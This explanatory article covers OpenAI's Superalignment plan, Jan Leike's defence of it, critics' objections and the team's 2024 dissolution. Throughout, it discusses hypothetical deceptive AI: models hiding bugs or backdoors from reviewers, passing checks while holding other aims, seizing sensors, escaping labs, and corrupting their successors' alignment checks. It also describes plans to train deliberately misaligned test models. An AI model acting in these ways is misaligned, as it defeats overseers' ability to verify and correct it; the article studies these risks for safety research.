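# Jan Leike's 2023 defense of OpenAI's Superalignment plan, and its skeptics

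## What OpenAI announced in July 2023 and how the plan was meant to work

Superalignment was a research project at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, to find out within four years how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. The plan was to have AI do most of the research. OpenAI announced the project in July 2023 and dissolved the team in May 2024. In August 2023, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published a podcast interview of nearly three hours with Jan Leike, who co-led the project with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and then its chief scientist.

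Leike had been OpenAI's head of alignment since 2021. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, including when nobody can check its work. Before joining OpenAI, he had completed a doctorate under the machine learning researcher Marcus Hutter, spent a short time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was the nonprofit's head of research. He brought a long list of doubts from listeners and online critics, and told his audience that, as far as he knew, the interview contained as much information about the project as anyone could find in public. Leike had also given a more technical interview in late July to Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, a podcast on research into extreme risks from AI. Many of the details below come from that episode, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*.

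In OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, seemed far off but could arrive within the decade, and that it could lead to human disempowerment or extinction. They used "superintelligence" instead of the more common "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because they meant a much higher level of capability. The Center for AI Safety explained in its newsletter on the announcement that AGI is about breadth of ability, meaning that a system performs well on a wide range of cognitive tasks, as humans do. Leike and Sutskever acknowledged that OpenAI had no method for steering a superintelligence.

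### Why the existing method would not scale

OpenAI aligned ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and OpenAI uses its scores to train the first model. Leike had helped develop the technique and thought it was the biggest success in technical AI safety so far. He was especially impressed by InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained this way. People preferred a small version of it to the untuned GPT-3, which had about a hundred times as many parameters.

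He nevertheless told 80,000 Hours that RLHF would fail for systems much smarter than people. The technique depends on a person being able to tell which of two answers is better. People mostly could for what ChatGPT did in 2023, but they will not be able to when a model writes an entire codebase, because no reviewer finds every bug in one. A model that loses reward only for the bugs reviewers catch may learn the rule "don't write bugs" or the rule "don't write bugs that humans find", since both fit the training data equally well. The feedback also gives the model a record of what reviewers miss, which it would need to hide a backdoor.

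Factual questions raise the same difficulty. A rater who believes something false will reward the model for repeating it, which trains the model to make things up. Raters also cannot reliably reward the model for stating a fact about biology they have never heard of, so it is trained to leave out correct information it could have given.

These examples reflected Leike's greatest worry, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as intended while people observe it but has other aims. He described his team's job as distinguishing such a model from one that is really trying to help, when the two look identical under observation. OpenAI added in a footnote to the announcement that current methods also assume a model cannot detect and undermine supervision during training, and that this assumption might fail too.

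### The goal, the deadline and the test of success

OpenAI's stated goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI able to do the work of a human alignment researcher and trustworthy enough for people to use its results. The company would run it on a vast amount of computing power to work on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI promised the whole effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

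OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical challenges in four years, a deadline Leike put at mid-2027 when he spoke to AXRP. He used "core technical challenges" to mean how to align an AI with a given set of human values, and left to others the questions of whose values to use and how to prevent misuse. He worked backwards from the deadline. The team should have the techniques for aligning the automated researcher after two years, with mostly engineering left to do. The researcher itself should be mostly finished after three years, leaving about a year for it to work on superintelligence. The schedule assumed that somebody would have built a model smart enough for the role by then. If nobody had, the project would take longer, but the danger would also be further off.

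The four-year deadline was a compromise, short enough to be useful if AI progressed quickly and long enough that Leike thought the team could meet it. He put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. When Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that stood at 15%, Leike pointed out that the market was for success within the four years, which could be much harder.

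In another footnote, OpenAI defined success as persuading researchers in machine learning and AI safety, with evidence and argument, that the problem was solved. Leike told Wiblin that external experts and auditors would have to examine the data and the code, because it is easy to convince yourself you did well at something you care about. OpenAI set no benchmark or threshold, but the test is still demanding because alignment researchers disagreed, as Leike acknowledged, about how hard the problem is and which approaches are promising.

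### Training, validation and a stress test

The method had three stages: train the automated researcher to be aligned, check whether the training worked, and then test the checks. OpenAI named two lines of research for the first stage, two for the second and one for the third.

Scalable oversight, the main training idea, means using AI to help people judge AI work that they could not judge alone. In the codebase example, a human reviewer cannot find every bug but can fairly easily confirm one that somebody points out. Because people can judge these suggestions, they can use ordinary RLHF to train an assistant to point out bugs. They can then use the assistant to help supervise the model that writes the code. In recursive reward modeling, the person and assistant together train a model for a harder task, and that model may become the assistant for a task harder still. In debate, two AIs argue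 opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Leike had favorites among these proposals but wanted to try all of them and measure which worked.

He could already cite one experiment, from a paper he coauthored. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models to write criticisms of summaries and gave the criticisms to human raters. Raters with this help found about 50% more flaws than raters without it. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that a person had written to mislead. But summaries are not hard to check. The task took people about ten minutes at most, and Saunders and colleagues warned that the benefit might not carry over to work that people struggle to evaluate.

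The other training idea was generalization. Even with assistants, people would check only a fraction of what a very productive AI does, so it matters how the model behaves on the rest. In 2023 nobody could predict this well. InstructGPT learned from examples almost entirely in English, yet it followed instructions in German, though it sometimes answered in English. ChatGPT learned to refuse requests for help with crimes, yet it would often comply if the user framed the request as role-play. Leike's team was studying this by splitting a dataset into easy items, which a small model gets right, and hard ones. The researchers trained a large model on only the easy items and measured how well it did on the hard ones. In a variant, the small model labels everything, mistakes included, and the large model learns from those labels. The small model stands in for future human supervisors, who will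 be weaker than the systems they supervise. Researchers call the strong model's performance under such training weak-to-strong generalization.

For validation, OpenAI planned to automate the search for inputs that make a model misbehave (robustness) and for problems in the model's internals (automated interpretability). Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, and OpenAI wanted to use another AI to do that work. It had made a first attempt earlier in 2023, covering all of the roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2, a small older model. GPT-4 received text along with a record of how strongly a given neuron responded to each word or word fragment, and wrote an explanation of what the neuron was for. To score the explanation, GPT-4 used it alone to predict the neuron's responses to new text. One neuron, for example, responded to mentions of Canada. Leike told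 Wiblin that most of the explanations were poor, partly because a single neuron often helps represent several unrelated concepts. He valued the procedure because it covered every neuron in the model, which no team of people could do by hand.

Leike insisted on keeping validation separate from training, because if developers train a model to pass a check, passing it tells them little about how the model behaves elsewhere. This is especially true of interpretability. Suppose a tool finds signs of deception inside a model, and the developers train the model until the signs disappear. The training may have removed the deception, or it may equally have taught the model to represent deception in a form the tool cannot read, and the developers could not tell which. Leike expected that training against the tools would make them useless. A method can be used for either training or validation, but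 not for both on the same model. He suggested to AXRP that the team might train one model with scalable oversight and another with generalization techniques, then use each method to check the model trained with the other.

In the last stage, adversarial testing, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the checks caught them. Training a model to copy itself out of the company's servers would risk creating what the team feared, so Leike proposed harmless goals instead. For example, a model might secretly try to run a Python command that does nothing, or to get a person to say a certain catchphrase. Experimenters can easily tell whether it succeeded. The team planned to study these models rather than repair them. It wanted to learn how hard it is to produce a model that deceives consistently and passes every test, and therefore how close ordinary models might be to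 becoming one.

### A worked example: the discriminator-critique gap

Scalable oversight fails if the AI assistant detects a problem but does not report it. Leike's team had a way to measure how often this happens.

The experimenters start with working code and plant bugs in some of it, so they know which version is worse. They fine-tune one base model both as a discriminator, which only has to classify code as buggy or not, and as a critic, which has to describe the bug in words that a person can check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the discriminator correctly flags 100 code samples as buggy and the critic correctly describes the bug in 70 of them. In the other 30, the model detects a bug but does not report it, so the discriminator-critique gap is 30 percentage points.

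The critic and the discriminator must share a base model, because if the critic came from a weaker one, the missing 30 might only show that the critic was less capable. Leike gave AXRP another reason a small gap would be reassuring. If a model planted malicious code, another copy of the same model would presumably recognize it, and a critic with a small gap would then point it out.

The argument assumes that fine-tuning a discriminator draws out the knowledge stored in the model. Leike thought it would, because fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the network at once and so can reach that knowledge wherever it is. In a deliberately unrealistic calculation, he supposed that a single neuron held the answer. Each labeled example would then rule out about half the remaining candidates, so the number of examples needed would grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. A network of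 300,000 neurons would need about 18 examples.

Filan raised the harder problem that the discriminator might learn to spot whatever looks wrong to people, which would bring back the weakness of RLHF. Leike proposed having AI systems plant the flaws and having people verify why each altered version is worse, though he conceded that this falls short of true ground truth. Even a gap of zero cannot rule out bugs that the discriminator also misses.

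Saunders and colleagues had measured the gap in 2022 with a somewhat different procedure. They compared the quality of the answers a discriminator chose with the quality of the answers that held up best under criticism. On summaries, the discriminator did better, and its lead stayed about the same as models grew. Results on artificial tasks were mixed, with a gap on logic puzzles and a reversed one on six-digit addition. Greater capability alone therefore did not reliably make models report more of what they could detect. The gap can also reflect things other than concealment. For example, a discriminator might recognize the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be bad without identifying any particular flaw. Some of the 30 samples in the example could be cases of this kind, where the critic could not have put the problem into words.

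### From one generation to the next

Leike told 80,000 Hours that his team's job was to make sure that a model very good at machine learning research could be trusted once it existed. Many readers had understandably taken the announcement's wording to mean that the team would build such a model. Leike expected models capable of this research to arrive whether or not OpenAI built them, and he did not think that building one would particularly favor alignment over other AI research. An untrustworthy model could write a persuasive paper recommending a technique that in fact gave it, or its successors, more power. Human reviewers might miss the flaw, just as scientists have sometimes taken decades to expose fake research.

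Leike pictured AI taking over alignment research task by task. He assumed that the rest of the industry would automate the tasks that resemble ordinary machine learning, such as coding and running experiments. His team would concentrate on work particular to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight. Most of the gains would come late, when people had few tasks left to do. If AI does 99% of the tasks and people do the remaining 1%, the same number of people can produce about 100 times as much research, and at 99.9% about 1,000 times. This was still far off in 2023. The team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it not smart enough to be much use.

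The final piece of the plan was bootstrapping, in which each aligned generation of AI helps to align the next, slightly more capable one. Leike said that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and that perhaps no human alive could work it out. But he thought people needed to align only the next model, GPT-N+1 if the current one is GPT-N, and that they could manage this. If human researchers can do that, an AI as capable as they are should be able to do it too. So people would align that AI first, and it would work out how to align its successor, which would do the same for the one after, until the series reached superintelligence. People would stay closely involved, publishing the results and asking outside researchers whether to act on them. At each step, Leike said, they would need enough evidence to be confident that the new model was aligned enough to do alignment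 research.

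## The technical objections and Leike's answers

Leike gave 80,000 Hours several reasons for thinking the plan would probably work. AI had developed in a way that was more favorable to alignment than he once expected. A few years earlier, AGI had seemed most likely to come from agents that learned from scratch by playing many different games. Such agents might have become very capable without understanding language or what people care about. Language models learn a great deal about both before anyone tries to align them. RLHF had also worked better than he expected. When he began the original research, he thought the team would probably fail to make it work well in the time it had. Researchers could also measure their progress on parts of the problem, and the first system they had to align would be only roughly human-level.

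Wiblin replied that a model may know exactly what people want without caring about it, and could act as if it shared their goals until it no longer needed to. Leike agreed that this was central to the worry. He said that understanding was a first step and that his team was trying to solve the problem of getting models to care. He was less sure about the future than about the research. When Wiblin put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI between 10% and 90%, Leike said he would probably give the same range.

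Paul Christiano, who had developed RLHF with Leike and Dario Amodei, accepted most of Leike's general points but found his list of good news one-sided. He said he would have expected some of the successes anyway and that Leike had not listed what had yet to work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this comment in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023) and went through Leike's arguments one by one. Leike himself had cautioned in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022) that aligning today's models would not guarantee success with stronger ones, though failing to align them would be a reason to expect failure.

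### Can people judge a solution they could not find?

One objection was that if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, nobody may be able to tell whether an AI's proposal for doing so is any good. Leike answered that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. For many problems, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one. Most computer scientists believe that for some of these problems no fast way exists, which is the conjecture that P does not equal NP. Leike also gave everyday examples. People can pick a good smartphone without being able to build one, and a manager can judge an employee's work in much less time than the work takes.

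Leike's most direct evidence about research came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In the 2022 essay he estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet reviewing committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Mowshowitz objected that most of the 1,000 hours go on routine work, so the difference in hours is weak evidence of which task needs harder thinking. He added that when two committees disagree about a paper, one of them must be wrong, so disagreement on 23% of papers means that more than a tenth of their decisions are wrong. The true figure could be higher, since both committees can make the same mistake.

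Leike also argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who found the solution could not convince anyone else to use it, so human research would face the same problem. But human colleagues mostly make honest mistakes, while training on reviewers' approval pushes an AI toward whatever reviewers accept. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute warned in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the AI's remaining errors will therefore cluster where reviewers are least likely to catch them, even if it has no hidden aims.

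Leike's remark that fake research can survive for decades counts against him here, because checking is hardest when an author wants the reader to miss the flaw. Leike conceded this in a 2022 essay. He gave the example that an AI could plant a backdoor in a new model just by controlling the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. Reviewers normally run a program to see whether it works, but they cannot safely run one that may contain an attack. Leike thought rewriting such a program from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw. Mowshowitz concluded that evaluation being easier than generation on average is little comfort, because if checking is easy for 99% of tasks and hard for 1%, deception should be expected in the 1%.

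Even good reviewers can end up accepting mostly bad work. Suppose, for illustration, that an automated researcher writes 10,000 proposals, 100 of them sound. If reviewers accept 95% of the sound proposals and 5% of the others, they will accept 95 sound proposals and 495 unsound ones. Rejecting good work does little harm, because the AI can easily produce more, but accepting bad work could be disastrous. To accept less of it, people need either better reviewing or an AI that rarely writes persuasive nonsense.

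Leike expected people to review with AI help. In a discussion of OpenAI's announcement on the forum LessWrong, he said the question was whether a smart AI could sneak something malicious past a motivated person assisted by a similarly smart AI. Critics had pointed out that some claims are much easier to make than to refute. To refute the claim that a large number is prime, for example, a debater would have to find a divisor. Leike replied that people could learn how a statistical test of primality works and accept its result. He said they should throw away any work that a model could support only with its own intuition. That rule guards against both errors and tricks, but it also discards correct results the model cannot explain. Christiano thought this loss could grow as AI improves. The alternative is to judge an AI by outcomes, which may reward it for seizing control of the sensors and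 computers that report them.

Leike's answer works better for some tasks than for others. He later distinguished crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether the work is right, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a paper's results imply. Bowkis and colleagues argued that alignment depends on fuzzy judgments that people get systematically wrong. In physics, experiments eventually correct such errors, as they did with the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through a medium called the aether, but alignment researchers cannot safely deploy a powerful AI to see whether it is misaligned.

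Some defenders of the plan made weaker claims about evaluation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of Leike's team, wrote in June 2024 that it takes months or years to write a paper and a couple of hours to judge one, though perhaps longer to catch fraud. He expected this advantage to have limits, since GPT-2 or even GPT-3 could not reliably have caught a malicious GPT-4. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thought the effort had a real chance of success but could fail in many ways. In a talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he stressed that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, and he favored automating experimental work first.

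Leike made a similar argument in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written after he had joined Anthropic. His team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. But he thought automated researchers could still do a great deal, because success could now be measured in many areas of alignment research and his team spent only a small part of its time on decisions that depend on taste. Those decisions, however, include whether a new model is safe enough to trust.

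### A deceptive model passes the same tests

Reviewers who use AI help also depend on that AI being honest. Wiblin asked how the team would know it was succeeding, since it would see the same results if a model were deceiving it. Leike called this one of the central problems. He was much more worried about measuring alignment than about improving it. He thought a reliable measure would solve a large part of the problem, because nobody would be excited to deploy a system they knew wanted to take over the world.

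Researchers do have advantages over a deceptive model because they can inspect and change its internals, erase its memory, and compare what it says in different situations. Leike joked that a model that still fooled them would at least be a very coherent liar.

People disagree about how likely ordinary training is to produce such a model. Wiblin imagined developers who catch nine lies in ten and accidentally reward the tenth. The model might develop a general aversion to lying, as most people do, or it might learn to lie only when it can get away with it. Leike said nobody knew and researchers should run experiments to find out.

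Mowshowitz thought the team was preparing for the wrong threat. Deliberately training misaligned models could show that its checks catch the kinds of deception it had thought of, but the dangerous kind would be one it had not anticipated, in a model more capable than its supervisors. He also shared Leike's worry that training against the checks would make them useless. Leike's rule of keeping validation separate from training reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because a team that keeps training new models until one passes is still selecting for models that pass.

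Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, asked Leike how he would tell if he was failing. Leike said he would watch progress on each line of research, how quickly AI was developing, and how well aligned GPT-5 was. Mowshowitz thought it would be fatal to rely on GPT-5 as a guide to superintelligence, because a method may work on one model only because that model is not capable enough to get around it.

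Leike shared some of this concern. When Wiblin asked what kept him awake at night, he said scalable oversight might not work and his team might be measuring the wrong thing. For example, he did not think simply optimizing the score for OpenAI's explanations of neurons would produce what the team wanted. He therefore answered the deception objection with a list of experiments, and did not claim to have a test that could settle whether a model was deceptive.

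### Too dangerous to use, or too late to help

An AI able to do alignment research might already be too dangerous to run. Leike associated this objection with researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. They argued that good alignment research requires creative planning toward a goal, a general ability that an AI could also use to seek power. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, argued against relying on AI to solve alignment.

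Leike answered in a 2022 essay that a much weaker system could help, and that his team could demonstrate this with models that posed no catastrophic risk. Such a system would not need internet access, persistent memory or long-term goals. His example was an AI that proves theorems, since a simple program can check every proof. Mowshowitz agreed that a theorem prover would be safe and useful but asked why anyone would call it a human-level researcher. He argued that either a person would still have to do the planning, which would leave the shortage of human researchers in place, or an AI would, which would raise the same objection again. He also doubted that developers could hit the narrow range between a model too weak to help and one too capable to align.

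John Wentworth, in *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), attacked the general idea of using one AI to control another. He compared it to the mayor of Tokyo asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla. He argued that such a plan is brittle because people cannot recover from its errors. They use an AI overseer because they cannot see the problems themselves, so when the overseer misses one, nobody else will notice. In his view, fixing every failure that critics can name does not help much, since something nobody thought of will go wrong.

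Many readers objected that engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. For example, storage systems keep redundant data so that software can recover from hardware faults. One reply was that engineers have a mathematical theory of how many errors a code can correct, and alignment has nothing comparable. Wentworth allowed that such a plan might work with excellent interpretability tools, but he thought the tools would then provide nearly all the safety.

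Leike's plan was less vulnerable to this criticism at the start than later. It began with an AI whose work experts could still read, and it combined several kinds of checks. Christiano, who doubted that the methods would work indefinitely, thought it very plausible that people could get huge amounts of research out of AI before takeover became a significant risk. Wiblin worried that a model might learn to escape from the lab and do enormous damage before it became very useful for alignment. Leike was fairly optimistic that the useful work would come first, but said companies had to measure models' ability to escape rather than guess at it.

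The objection about timing was harder to answer. Most of the team's daily work was ordinary machine learning, so an AI able to automate it could also speed up the development of more capable AI. Wiblin asked what would happen if AI began to improve itself extremely quickly. Leike said that automated alignment research was probably the best plan he knew of for that case, because only automated researchers could keep pace, and that the team should prepare as much as possible in advance. In the 2022 essay, he had written that once AI did the research, a company could move computing power from capabilities to alignment whenever its safety methods fell short. Mowshowitz replied that a company has too little incentive to do so, because it benefits from being first but bears only a small part of the harm if its AI kills everyone.

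Extra computing power may also help alignment less than it helps capabilities. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* observed that developers can ultimately measure capabilities by an objective measure such as revenue, while judging alignment depends on fallible human judgment. Simon Lermen, in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* (2026), argued that automation would speed up capabilities more than alignment. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a paper on AI agents that train other models to behave better, listed the same imbalance among its concerns.

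When Wiblin asked for the best argument against the whole approach, Leike first said that automated research might come too late to help, leaving people to solve much of the problem themselves. He said his team would still do mostly the same work in that case, because any progress would let people align more capable systems and delay the first catastrophic failure. This is a good reason to do the research, but it does not show that researchers would finish in time. In January 2026 Leike wrote that AI had begun to automate AI research, and that people might not have much time to work out how to align superintelligence.

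### Errors that build up between generations

Mowshowitz argued that aligning the first automated researcher would not be enough. He compared the process to a game of telephone. If model A aligned B, B aligned C and C aligned D, he expected each to pass on its flaws and add new ones. Leike wanted each model to be aligned enough for research, but Mowshowitz thought this would work only if later models could somehow recover the alignment that earlier ones had lost.

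Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned model. The chance that ten steps in a row succeed is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If the team's checks catch four failures in five and the team repairs them, the risk per step falls to 1% and the chance of ten successes rises to about 90%.

This improvement assumes that a misaligned model is no better than any other at passing the checks. If half of the failures are deceptive models that the checks never catch, the risk per step is 3% and the chance of ten successes is about 74%. Later steps could be riskier, because a deceptive model that passes will help design the checks on its successor. The calculation also treats the steps as independent. If all ten succeed or fail together because of a single strength or flaw in the method, the chance of success without any checks could be as high as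 95%, but a failure would affect every step.

One of Wentworth's readers proposed a more hopeful version of the chain. Tokyo starts with an ordinary policeman, who trains a slightly more powerful one, who trains another. At some point a still-loyal policeman may warn that the next one would be a Godzilla. Leike's plan also allowed for stopping, since it required enough evidence at every step to trust the next model. This works as long as the models doing the research are still honest and can recognize the danger.

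The evidence can mislead even when the AI researchers are honest. Suppose each of five tests has a one-in-ten chance of passing a misaligned model. If the tests are independent, such a model passes all five once in 100,000 times, but if they all rest on the same wrong assumption, it could pass all five once in ten times. Bowkis and colleagues expected research done by AIs to be especially prone to shared errors, because the AIs would have the same weights and training data. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* added that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes.

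Leike had suggested in that essay that models could replicate important results many times. Copies of one model would catch chance errors this way, but they would probably repeat any error of judgment they shared. Cross-checking models trained by different methods, as he suggested in 2023, would make the checks more independent.

### Whether alignment is possible at all

A listener asked whether Leike had seen computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's arguments that nobody can control an advanced AI. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he had looked at the paper and was not persuaded. He said that a theoretical argument needs assumptions, and that it was still unclear whether these would hold. He admitted that alignment could turn out to be impossible and that he had no proof otherwise. His team would look for a counterexample by trying to align AI.

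In a comment on Leike's 2022 essay, Yampolskiy described a narrower disagreement. One of his arguments applied only to an AI that follows direct orders, an approach he did not regard as alignment and said everyone agreed would not work. Another involved Rice's theorem, a computer science result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property. Yampolskiy accepted that this does not rule out alignment, because developers can design a particular AI to have the properties they want. He and Leike saw many of the same difficulties but made opposite predictions about whether people could overcome all of them, especially within four years. Yampolskiy hoped he was wrong but could not find evidence of enough progress.

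Leike's reply therefore rebuts a claim that alignment is provably impossible, but it gives no reason to think the plan will succeed. In the LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's announcement, one participant argued that AI companies should have much stronger theoretical foundations before they try to build a human-level alignment researcher. Leike had already accepted in his 2022 essay that developers always bear the burden of showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned, and he expected to meet that burden mainly with experimental evidence.

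## What Leike said about OpenAI, and what happened by May 2024 and after

The plan also depended on OpenAI as a company. Leike's team needed OpenAI's chips, and someone would have to hold a model back if the team's methods were not ready in time. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the promise of 20% of OpenAI's compute showed the company was "actually really serious about this problem", since nobody had forced it to make that promise. He was fairly confident that his team could get a lot more compute if it had a good plan for using it.

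Wiblin asked what would happen if Leike warned his colleagues that alignment was unsolved and they ignored him for commercial reasons or because of internal politics. Leike answered that the decision would not be his. OpenAI reviewed each model's safety before release, and the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company had the last say and could refuse to deploy a model even if there was a commercial reason to do so. He also wanted governments involved, perhaps through something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

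Leike said that if AI became very powerful before anyone could align it, his team would show all its evidence and urge every leading AI company to slow down. A listener suggested that OpenAI promise not to deploy systems above some level of capability until scientists broadly agreed that alignment was solved for those systems. Leike did not offer that promise, but said OpenAI would have to convince scientists in the end, because he did not think the world would let it build something catastrophically dangerous.

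Leike himself raised the objection that a safety researcher at an AI company faces competing incentives. He replied that AI companies were among the best places for alignment research because they had money, a reason to spend it on alignment, and early access to new models for their researchers. His team had worked with GPT-4 for months before the public could use it. Wiblin said he did not share the objection and compared it to asking a robber why he robs banks, when the answer is that banks have the money.

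### What the 20% pledge meant

OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. Leike explained that this covered everything OpenAI could already use and everything it had ordered, so the pledge was larger than 20% of the chips running that summer. But the pledge would not grow as OpenAI secured more compute.

One skeptical listener asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much more than in alignment. Leike thought the right comparison was with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, which he said the pledge would much more than triple. He added that the compute was for solving the problem, not necessarily for his team, and that another team good at running methods at large scale might use much of it.

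The wording also didn't specify when OpenAI would use the compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023 and that its yearly compute then grew from 100 units to 200, 400 and 800. The table shows three ways to use 20% of the original 100 units, with each year's share of OpenAI's total in parentheses.

| Year | OpenAI's total | 20 units every year | 20 units spread evenly over four years | 20 units, mostly in the last year |
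|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| 2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| 3 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 1 (0.25%) |
| 4 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 17 (2.1%) |

Under the last reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise without ever using much more than 2% of a year's compute on the problem. This reading is plausible, because a person familiar with the team's work told Fortune's AI editor that OpenAI never gave the team clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The person said it could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power…*).

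Wiblin told listeners in his introduction to the interview that OpenAI would give the project "over 20% of their computational resources". He didn't mention that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, so listeners could easily have thought it was larger than it was.

### The board's power

The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* recounts that OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit whose board had a duty to put humanity's safety above the company's success. In November 2023, three months after the interview came out, the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it, and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Sutskever, a director, voted for the firing and gave Altman the news. Employees rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part, and Altman was back within days. Senator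 Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan later wrote to Altman that new directors had replaced three of the four who voted to remove him, leaving a "dramatically different board".

Much of the evidence about the firing comes from a 2026 trial in Oakland. Elon Musk, another founder, had sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft, over what he called a betrayal of the nonprofit's mission. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that no single cause had led to the firing. Click2Houston (2026) quoted her describing a pattern of behavior related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Natasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the board had "real doubts" that it could trust what Altman said, according to Piedmont Exedra. She also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the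 business.

Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board about what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year…* (2026) reported that he confirmed he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. So when he and Leike announced Superalignment in July 2023, he was already considering whether to act against Altman, whose company would have to supply the compute.

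The directors were not trying to stop a release, so these events did not directly test the power Leike had described. They did show how hard it was for the board to uphold a decision that employees and investors opposed. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reported testimony from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors for the board Altman would return to. They vetoed at least two, although Nadella described Microsoft's input as suggestions.

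A board also cannot stop a release it does not know about. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury…*, 2026). In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Microsoft had launched an early ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning this, and McCauley learned of it from an employee who took her aside.

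Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Bret Taylor, the current board chair, told the jury that Altman had been forthright with board members. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. The jury was deciding Musk's claims, so its verdict does not settle whether the board could have stopped a dangerous release.

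OpenAI has since changed the structure Leike relied on. It reorganized as a for-profit company in October 2025, and the nonprofit now holds 26% of it. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the for-profit board, which makes them less independent of the business than Leike's answer implied.

### The resignations and the end of the team

Sutskever never returned to work after the firing, and Kahn's sources said he did not help direct the team after that November. They thought the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. In May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and on May 15 Leike posted "I resigned".

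Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on May 17. He wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be "the best place in the world to do this research", as quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which he said had been happening for years. He also wrote that over the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough compute.

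Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team, ten months into a four-year project, and would fold its work into the company's other research. The roughly 25 remaining members were to move to other teams.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike in a reply on X and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to improve as the stakes rose with each model. They called for rigorous testing, "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn read this as a shift toward testing models under development and away from the Superalignment team's job of working out how to make future, more powerful models safe.

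There is a case for spreading safety researchers across a company. Holmes raised the possibility in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, while granting that critics had good reason to be skeptical. Leike himself had expected other teams to do some of the work. But researchers scattered among product groups have less standing than a team with its own leaders to ask for compute, or to complain in public when they don't get any.

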